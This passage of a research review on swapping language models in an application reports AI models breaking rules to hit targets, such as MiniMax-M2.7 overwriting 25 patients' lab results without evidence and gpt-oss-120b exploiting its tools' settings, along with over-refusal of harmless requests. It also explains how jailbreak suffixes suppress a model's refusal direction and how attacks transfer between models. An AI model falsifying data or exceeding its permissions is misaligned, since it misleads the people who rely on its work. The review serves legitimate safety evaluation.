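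The same distinction may explain why two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between models that accept images. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image reaches the language part of the model as internal numbers, so an image attack behaves like an internal attack. When they attacked the same kind of model with text, the success rate on new models ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when both models were built on the same language model.

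These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues. Reversing the order of the two numbers doesn't change the distances between prompts, so the two models in the example would have a similarity of 1. Text attacks would transfer perfectly between them, as both accounts predict, but internal attacks would not. Someone who emails the shop can send text but can't edit the model's internal numbers, so the shop mostly faces the kind of attack that can transfer.

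### How a suffix prevents a refusal

Some attacks try to stop a model from refusing a harmful request by adding a suffix, a string of apparent nonsense found by an automated search. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines how these suffixes prevent refusals, using 100 suffixes generated for each of 100 requests on each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

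Their analysis uses a model's *refusal direction*, its average representation of harmful prompts minus its average representation of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had already found that adding this direction to a model's representation makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes it refuse fewer harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues found three properties that went with successful transfer, both to new requests and to new models:

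- Without the suffix, the request's representation was only weakly aligned with the refusal direction.
- The suffix pushed the representation strongly away from the refusal direction.
- The suffix also moved the representation a long way in other directions. This mattered less than the push, and how much it mattered depended on the model.

When Ball and colleagues tried a suffix made for one request on another request to the same model, the similarity in meaning between the two requests made little difference, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in success. When the researchers used their findings to modify existing attacks, the attacks succeeded more often, which suggests that the properties they had identified contribute to an attack's success.

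On this account, a suffix transfers when it also pushes the second model's representation away from that model's own refusal direction. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's did on Llama. This is the same asymmetry as in the Arena. But the account doesn't explain why one string would have this effect on two models. That requires similar representations, similar training or a common ancestor.

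### Weaknesses inherited from a base model

Developers often fine-tune a released model for their own purpose. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether the fine-tuned model keeps the original's weaknesses. They made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight released, safety-tuned chat models, for tasks such as general instructions, mathematics and programming. Attacks developed on a version's own base model generally transferred to it better than attacks developed on an unrelated model.

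Tan and colleagues used a standard search method to create attacks on base models, then tried the attacks on fine-tuned versions of those models. The attacks succeeded 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the base model. This was between a third and just over half of the success rate when they ran the same method directly on the fine-tuned versions. They calculated the transfer rates by dividing the number of attacks that worked on both models by all attempts, so the rates would be higher if they counted only attacks that worked on the base model.

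Inherited weaknesses were also hard to remove. When Tan and colleagues used a stronger attack method, transfer remained high after they compressed the fine-tuned models and fell only moderately after further training on human preferences. However, this method often worked even when the attacks came from an unrelated base model. Attacks can therefore transfer without common ancestry, though common ancestry makes transfer more likely.

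The ancestry and representation explanations overlap. For Llama-2-7B, a simple classifier using only the base model's representations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether an attack would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not in the classifier's training data. Fine-tuning seems to preserve much of the base model's internal structure, including the flaws that attacks exploit.

### Testing the explanation with a defence

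If attacks transfer because models have similar representations, then changing a model's representations should stop them. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this idea. It trains a small add-on that pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model, the anchor. The training also steers the model towards refusing harmful prompts and preserves its answers to harmless ones. It uses 30 harmful prompts and no attacks.

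Wertheizer and colleagues then tried 2,000 attack strings made on 20 models. On Mistral-7B, their defense cut the success rate from 36.6% to 1.1%. On the other four models they defended, the rate started at about 6% or less and ended between 0% and 1.1%, so most of the evidence comes from Mistral.

They also trained a version of the Mistral defence without the part that pushes representations away from the anchor. If the attacks got through because the representations were similar, this version should have been more vulnerable.

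| Defended Mistral | Success of transferred attacks | Change in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | Similarity to the anchor on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the push away from the anchor | 1.1% | +4.1 points | 0.28 |
| Without it | 0.0% | +32.4 points | 0.58 |

The attacks failed even without the push, although the model's similarity to the anchor was twice as high. (This similarity measure also runs from 0 to 1, but it differs from the one Angell and colleagues used.) The push made the defence more usable, because the model refused far fewer harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues call the push the core security mechanism, but the rest of the training seems to have been enough to stop the attacks. AnchorRep is therefore weak evidence about why attacks transfer, though it is a promising defence for Mistral.

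Their comparison of undefended models also complicates the explanation. Within families of related models, attacks transferred better between more similar models. The correlation was +0.91, or +0.78 with the inclusion of one model whose attacks transferred much better to its relatives than theirs did to it. Across families, more similar pairs tended to show less transfer, with a correlation of −0.34. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

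One possible reason is that some models resist almost every attack. In this comparison, attacks from every source worked on Llama-3 at most 1% of the time, but on NeuralChat 60% to 82% of the time. With differences that large, the target model's robustness may matter much more than its similarity to the source. Angell and colleagues' statistic is less sensitive to this because it measures which attacks work on a target, not how many. Even so, the negative correlation is a problem for the representation explanation, because pairs from different families most resemble a change of vendor.

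Shared training data could cause both similar representations and the transfer of attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues cite Zeyu Michael Li and others (2025), who found that overlap in training data increases both. Similar representations would then partly reflect training on the same material.

The defence was also less effective against some attacks that recast a harmful request in different terms. When Wertheizer and colleagues ran one such attack directly on the defended models, its success rate fell only from 50% to 42% on Llama-3 and didn't change on Mistral. These attacks may depend more on how models interpret and follow instructions, as Dziemian and colleagues suggested for the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, but Wertheizer and colleagues didn't test this.

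### From small open models to closed frontier models

The models in these experiments have at most 70 billion parameters, many have fewer than 15 billion, and several date from 2023. Wertheizer and colleagues leave open whether their defence would need more training examples on frontier models. Angell and colleagues found a tighter relationship among their larger models, but six models are too few to show that this trend continues in frontier models.

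The type of attack also limits the comparison. Ball and colleagues studied only optimised suffixes, and the main tests of inheritance and of AnchorRep also used attacks optimised by automated search on open models. Such strings rarely work on recent closed models. These experiments are less informative about attacks in ordinary language, which can transfer much more often. Angell and colleagues' 33 strategies cover a wider range, so their result is the most relevant of the four.

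The distinction between text and internal attacks should hold for models of any size, since the argument for it doesn't depend on size. Inheritance probably matters for frontier models too. We expect an attack that exploits a weakness in the model underlying Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to work on both, unless the safeguards around one of them block it. For most closed models, though, outsiders don't know whether a new version was trained from the old one or from scratch.

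Outsiders can't calculate how similar two closed models are, because the calculation requires access to the models' internal representations. A vendor could compare its own models, but a developer switching between vendors has to run the attacks on both models.

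## Does a replacement model fail in the same ways as the old one?

An application can fail without anyone attacking it. The refund agent might misread the returns policy, turn away a customer who is owed money, or send a reply that the shop's software can't parse. After a swap, the new model may repeat these failures, avoid them or introduce new ones. Researchers who compared models from different vendors found that they share many of their mistakes. Others compared successive releases from the same vendor and found that a single upgrade can sharply change how often a model breaks rules or refuses requests.

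### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose the agent must choose one of four actions for each email: refund, replace, decline or pass to staff. The shop tests models A and B on the same 100 emails, and each chooses correctly 90 times.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 86 | 4 |
| A wrong | 4 | 6 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 92 emails. This makes them look more alike than they are, because any two accurate models agree on most emails simply by being right. If A's and B's mistakes were independent, both would be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, which adds up to 82%. *Error consistency*, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

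k = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A score of 0 means that the models' mistakes are independent, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same emails.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts only identical answers. Say that A and B choose the same wrong action on four of the six emails they both get wrong. They then agree on 90 emails. With three wrong actions to choose from, chance agreement is 81% plus a third of 1%, or 81.3%, so

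CAPA = (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.46

CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to every option. Two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 between the same two actions pick different actions, but their probabilities are nearly identical, and CAPA reflects that similarity.

If the shop swaps A for B, its error rate stays at 10%. B avoids four of A's ten mistakes, repeats the other six and makes four new ones. If the two models' mistakes were independent, we'd expect B to repeat only one of A's ten.

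### Rival models often give the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

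Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. They also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

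Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If one wrong option is nearly right, most models that miss the question will pick it, and so will most people. Part of the agreement between models therefore comes from the questions. This still matters to the shop, because an email that is easy to misread in a particular way will remain so after the swap.

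Shared errors can also affect the same person at several companies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection is a mistake.

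In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked at forecasts instead of exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each event is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 events that all three had predicted correctly with near certainty. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

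Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to one forecaster with some noise. The correlations exaggerate the similarity, though, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to say 40% or 60% for events that happen half the time, their forecasts are unrelated. But both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

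The models forecast better than coin-tossers, but the same effect also raises their correlations. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors in the same way and used similarly hard questions. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

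### A second vendor as a backup or a checker

A backup from another vendor is useful in an outage even if it makes many of the same mistakes, because the shop mainly needs a working model. But the backup will also get most of the emails wrong that the usual model gets wrong. In the example, B fails on six of the ten emails that A fails on.

Shared mistakes matter more when B checks A's work. Suppose B also chooses an action for every email, and the shop sends each disagreement to a member of staff. Staff would see ten emails and catch six of A's mistakes. The other four would get through because B made the same wrong choice. The check would cut the error rate from 10% to 4%, but it would have cut it to about 0.3% if the two models' mistakes were independent.

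Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula. Let b(x) be the chance that the first model makes an error on case x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. Then

P(an error escapes) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] and E[t] are averages over all cases. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the first model are also hard for the checker.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 emails are clear and 10 are ambiguous. Each model fails on 5% of the clear emails and 55% of the ambiguous ones, which averages 10%. Even if the models fail independently within each group, both fail on 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of emails. Multiplying their average failure rates would predict 1%. Ghanem calls the observed rate divided by the predicted rate the coincident-failure ratio, which is 3.25 here.

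Hard cases are enough to make models fail on the same inputs, even when the models have nothing in common. As Ghanem recounts, Knight and Leveson found the same effect in 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification. Shared training data can add to this overlap, even between models from different vendors. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem's larger claim, that models which write, defend and test software will all fail together, is still a hypothesis.

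A check that doesn't use a language model, such as the £100 limit, doesn't share the models' mistakes.

Checkers that grade an answer instead of producing their own tend to favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% correct compared with 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A company that used its old model to grade possible replacements could end up choosing the one most like the old model.

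Choosing a sufficiently different model does help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in two stages. They first collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, as a zip program would. Two texts that compress well together have patterns in common. They adjusted the result for how often each character appears, so that it mainly reflected the order of the characters.

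They then tested the same models on ten other benchmarks. For each pair, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong, measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for how common each wrong answer was among the other models. (For A and B, the raw score is 4 out of 14, or 0.29. The corrected score is about 0.27 if all the wrong actions are equally common.) The corrected score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar text.

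Even the most different pairs shared more failures than chance would predict, but only about half as many as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. The relationship with compression was modest. It had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four individually.

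### Rule-breaking can rise or fall after an upgrade

A vendor has time to fix a model's faults before releasing its successor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether successors are safer than the models they replace for one type of failure, in which an agent breaks a rule to hit a target even though nobody has attacked it or asked it to break the rule.

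The ODCV-Bench benchmark has 40 scenarios. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. MiniMax-M2.7 attributed these results to data entry errors without any evidence and overwrote all 25.

Each scenario has one version that tells the agent it must reach the target and another that only makes the target attractive. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means a deliberate violation. Li and colleagues used the median score, leaving out any score a model gave its own run. Across 12 current models, the violation rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

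Li and colleagues then ran the same scenarios on the predecessors of nine models. The rate fell in five families and rose in four.

| Upgrade | Old rate | New rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
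| Kimi K2-0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax-M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The Grok and GPT successors broke rules more often than the models they replaced, and only these two increases are clearly larger than sampling noise. None of the five decreases is, although the average severity score clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. The split of five decreases and four increases is therefore weak evidence of whether upgrades usually help.

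These rates could change under other conditions. The scenarios are artificial, and nobody checked the judges' scores by hand, although 96.5% of the time at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation. The agent's role also mattered. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical task, models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The average in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how a refund agent will behave after the same upgrade.

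The models could usually recognise their own violations afterwards. When Li and colleagues gave each model the record of its runs and the judges' scoring guide, the 11 models with any violations identified 247 of 298. So a model that breaks a rule while working might still catch the violation when it checks the work, but a model that doesn't know the right answer will probably approve its own wrong one. The scoring guide explained in detail what to look for, though, and a shop would have to write its own.

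### Refusals also change between releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) studied models that accept both text and images. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, to draw out harmful answers. The researchers gave the prompts to four models and later to those models' successors, and people rated how harmful each answer was. The prompts are jailbreak attempts, so the study isn't strictly about failures without an attacker, but it shows how refusals can change between releases.

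| Upgrade | Old success rate | New success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The new GPT and Claude models refused far fewer prompts outright than the old ones, which helps to explain why more attacks succeeded. The change also differed by type of input. For GPT, the success rate of attacks with images tripled from 9% to 27%, while that of text attacks fell slightly, from 30% to 26%. Anyone who tested the upgrade with text alone would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in successful image attacks.

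The two rounds used different groups of raters, and a stricter second group could make every successor look worse. Stricter rating can't explain all of the results, though, since two families improved. The paper's main text and full results both show an overall rise, but the size of the increases is less certain because the main text gives lower first-round rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

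Over a longer period, newer models tend to be safer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, and newer models tended to have lower rates (the rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61). The rates fell consistently in the Claude and GPT families, but less steadily in Gemini and Qwen.

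GPT models improved on the hospital robot test, but GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.1 on ODCV-Bench. The tests measure different behaviour. The hospital robot should refuse an openly harmful order, whereas the ODCV-Bench agent has a legitimate task and should accept missing its target. Training a model to refuse harmful orders doesn't necessarily make it better at accepting a missed target.

An upgrade can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one, and models refused 11.9% of these on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, but later Gemini models refused far fewer. Within both families, the versions that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones, although each family had only seven models.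 In the shop, a similar change would mean that the agent pays fewer doubtful claims but also turns down more honest ones.

### The format of answers can change too

The shop's software expects tool calls and other data in a fixed format, so a correct answer in the wrong format can still break it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. Code for logging users in and querying databases stayed stable across the models. Tasks that asked for JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs, changed more:

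- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of descriptive data.
- Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error that their code reported.
- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python.
- Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code.

On one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON. Chishti and colleagues attribute the empty output to security concerns. Such a refusal may be harder to spot than one in words, because empty JSON is still valid. If the shop's software requested a customer's open orders and received an empty list, it could show that the customer had none.

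This was a small, exploratory study. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times by hand through Claude's website, which doesn't show the exact version of a model or let users keep its settings constant. Their results show that these changes occur, but not how common they are. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced update, but ordinary randomness could also explain the difference.

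The evidence is stronger that a model's output can change while its name stays the same. Chishti and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They also cite Anthropic's account of three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into answers.

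### Similar mistakes, different rates

Two models can share many mistakes and still differ in how often they break rules. On ODCV-Bench, Grok 4.20 committed 49 violations in 78 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in 80, so a swap between them would have either removed the violations or introduced them, depending on its direction. Agreement on exam questions couldn't have predicted this difference, because it measures whether two models give the same wrong answers, not whether they follow a rule when they can't reach a target.

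A plausible explanation for the difference is that many mistakes come from hard questions and shared training text, while refusals and rule-following depend more on each vendor's safety tuning, which can change with every release. None of these studies tested this directly.

Even for rule-breaking alone, the overlap between two models' failures doesn't show whether a swap will help. Li and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families, over 80 runs per model.

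| Swap | Violations by the smaller model | Repeated by the larger model | New in the larger model | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b | 23 | 19 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35 | 22 | 1 | 0.63 |

Error consistency, calculated here from Li and colleagues' counts, is almost the same for both pairs of models, but violations rose from 23 to 29 in one family and fell from 35 to 23 in the other. They traced some of gpt-oss-120b's new violations to its greater ability. It read its tools' source code and found settings to exploit, whereas the smaller model had run the tools as documented and accepted the result.

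## Can safety tuning be carried from one model to another?

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and safety tuning works by changing them. The refund agent's harness doesn't contain the weights, so when the shop swaps its model, it loses the old model's safety tuning, including any the shop added itself, and gets whatever safety tuning the new vendor has done.

A developer can't copy the tuned weights into a model with a different design, because the weights have no counterparts there. But the developer may be able to reuse the examples the old model learned from, a direction in its internal representations, or its answers.

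### The same examples can give different results

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) tuned two open models on the same 2,000 English safety examples. They then gave each model harmful requests in five languages and used a language model to judge which answers were unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu (average) |
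|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2% before, 0.6% after | 46.0% before, 24.2% after |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.9% before, 1.9% after | 41.4% before, 41.3% after |

The examples worked on both models in English. In the other languages, they nearly halved Llama's unsafe answers but made no difference to Qwen's average. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.7% to 6.6% in Korean but rose from 72.9% to 75.8% in Swahili. A second judge rated far fewer answers as unsafe, but the pattern was the same, with Llama's average falling from 32.6% to 16.0% and Qwen's only from 22.2% to 21.6%. A developer who tuned Qwen on Llama's old examples and tested it only in English would wrongly conclude that the safety tuning had fully carried over.

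Shin and Hwang also found a way to move tuned weights directly, but only between copies of one model. They tuned one copy on the safety examples and another on ordinary instructions in a language such as Korean, then built a third model with some layers from each. For Llama, this cut the average share of unsafe answers from 53.9% in the language-tuned copies to 31.4%, with no further training. The layers fit together because both copies started from the same weights, which wouldn't be true of models from two vendors.

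### Harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals

The language-tuned copies gave more unsafe answers than the original models, although their training was meant only to teach a language. The share of Qwen's Korean answers that were unsafe rose from 10.7% to 44.6%. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. A developer that retrains a new model for its own task may therefore damage the model's original safety tuning.

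In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with SafeTune, their software for testing and repairing fine-tuned models. They trained four open models on harmless material from up to five domains and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the change in this average in percentage points.

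| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Seth and colleagues found that training on code barely affected Qwen3-4B but cut the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.2-3B refused from 78.1% to 13.6%. A developer who had fine-tuned Qwen safely could therefore repeat the training on Llama and lose most of its refusals. The study used one training recipe and ran each combination once, so the exact figures could change, but a drop this large is unlikely to be noise.

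The averages also hide large differences between tests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful prompts in one set and 22.1% in another.

General tests can miss the failures that matter most to a particular business. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. Before the training, it already refused only 8.3% of prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions, and afterward it refused none. The share of its answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. If the shop trained a new model on its past refund decisions, a general refusal test might likewise miss that the model had become more likely to pay doubtful claims.

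### Some repair methods work across model families

One way to restore lost refusals is to patch the weights. The developer takes two copies of the model, one with extra safety training and one without, and adds the difference between them to the fine-tuned model:

patched weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (weights with safety training − weights without)

α sets the strength of the patch. The calculation takes seconds but needs both reference copies. Some other methods repeat the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects refusals, which takes hours. Others train the finished model to avoid harmful answers.

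A patch raised the refusal rate of the Llama-3.2-3B that had fallen to 13.6% to 68.0%, constrained training raised it to 89.0%, and training against harmful answers raised it to 99.1%. The last two figures are higher than the original model's 78.1%, but a higher refusal rate doesn't in itself make a model better, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. Seth and colleagues therefore measure refusals of harmless prompts and performance on ordinary tasks separately.

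The three best patching methods had refusal rates within 0.3 points of each other across eight combinations of model and domain, with models from different families. Several constrained-training methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between families, with refusal rates of 22% or less.

A developer can reuse a good patching method after a swap but still has to calculate a new patch from copies of the new model and find the right strength. Seth and colleagues tested a patch on a Llama-3.2-3B medical assistant whose refusal rate had dropped from 87.0% to 57.5% during fine-tuning. At full strength, the patch cut refusals further, to 13.5%, and reduced the model's score on medical exam questions to 20.7%. With the strength, α, set to 0.2, it raised refusals to 72.0% and left the exam score almost unchanged at 50.0%.

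### Two Qwen models could use each other's safety direction

The refusal direction, which some researchers call a *safety direction*, is a single list of numbers and so much smaller than a set of weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, calculate it from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and build it permanently into the model. They change each weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal representation:

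new W = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the safety direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α is again the strength. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ · x)ŝ to the matrix's output. For a typical input, this pushes the representation towards refusal.

The direction has one number for each dimension of the representation, so a developer can copy it directly only to a model of the same width. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, and Abu Shairah and colleagues edited each with its own direction and then with the other's. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of jailbreaks, where each attempt is one prompt and one answer.

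| Model | Jailbreak set | Unedited | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% |

The borrowed direction helped both models, and on WildJailbreak the smaller model did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by at most about two points. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak still worked on the edited 32B model about three quarters of the time.

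A direction can be copied between two models of equal width, but it may be meaningless in the second model, because models can store the same information along different axes, as Gupta and colleagues showed. The Qwen directions probably worked because the two models come from the same vendor and series, and their axes line up. Abu Shairah and colleagues leave open which parts of training make the axes line up.

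A direction must also come from a model that represents harmful and harmless prompts differently. Dolphin models are versions of open models, trained not to refuse. When Abu Shairah and colleagues calculated a direction from a 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model and added it back, the refusal rate fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. When they calculated it with a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, the rate rose to 86.0% and stayed there after they removed the prompt.

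For a developer who also plans to fine-tune, it matters whether the safety direction is added before or after. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on general instructions cut its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%. Adding the safety direction afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, while adding it before fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%.

### Different models need a learned map

Most pairs of models differ in width or in how their axes line up, so a developer needs to translate a safety direction from one model to the other. Suppose one model represents prompts with two numbers and another with three. A harmless prompt about kettles is (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 0, 2) in the second, and one about parcels is (0, 1) in the first and (1, 0, 0) in the second. A map that turns (a, b) into (b, 0, 2a) fits both prompts. If the first model's safety direction is (3, 1), the map gives (1, 0, 6) for the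 second, although nobody has shown the second model a harmful prompt.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, used this idea to carry safety directions from language models to image and video generators:

1. Calculate a direction in the language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe similar scenes, one safe and one unsafe.
2. Give harmless prompts to both models and fit a map between their representations.
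3. Send the direction through the map and rescale it to suit the generator.
4. Add the result to the generator's representation of each new prompt.

The borrowed directions reportedly reduced unsafe images about as well as directions calculated on the generators themselves, with similar image quality. The models are partly related, though, because image generators read prompts with a component called a text encoder, and two of the generators use encoders from the Qwen family of language models. The directions also make pictures milder instead of producing refusals, so the result is only indirect evidence about an agent that must decide whether to pay a refund.

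In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned maps between the activations of seven open language models from three families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of models. Earlier methods usually matched each layer of one model to a single layer of the other. Combining several neighbouring layers worked better, especially between models from different families.

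They tested the maps with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representation, used here to detect when the model is making up an answer. When they used one model's probe on another model through a map, it scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. This is better than guessing, but a developer would want a much more accurate probe before relying on it. Sudakov and colleagues warn that the same correspondence between models can be used to weaken refusals.

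### A model can learn from its predecessor's answers

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the shop's old model turned down doubtful claims, a student trained on its replies could learn from those refusals as it would from any other examples.

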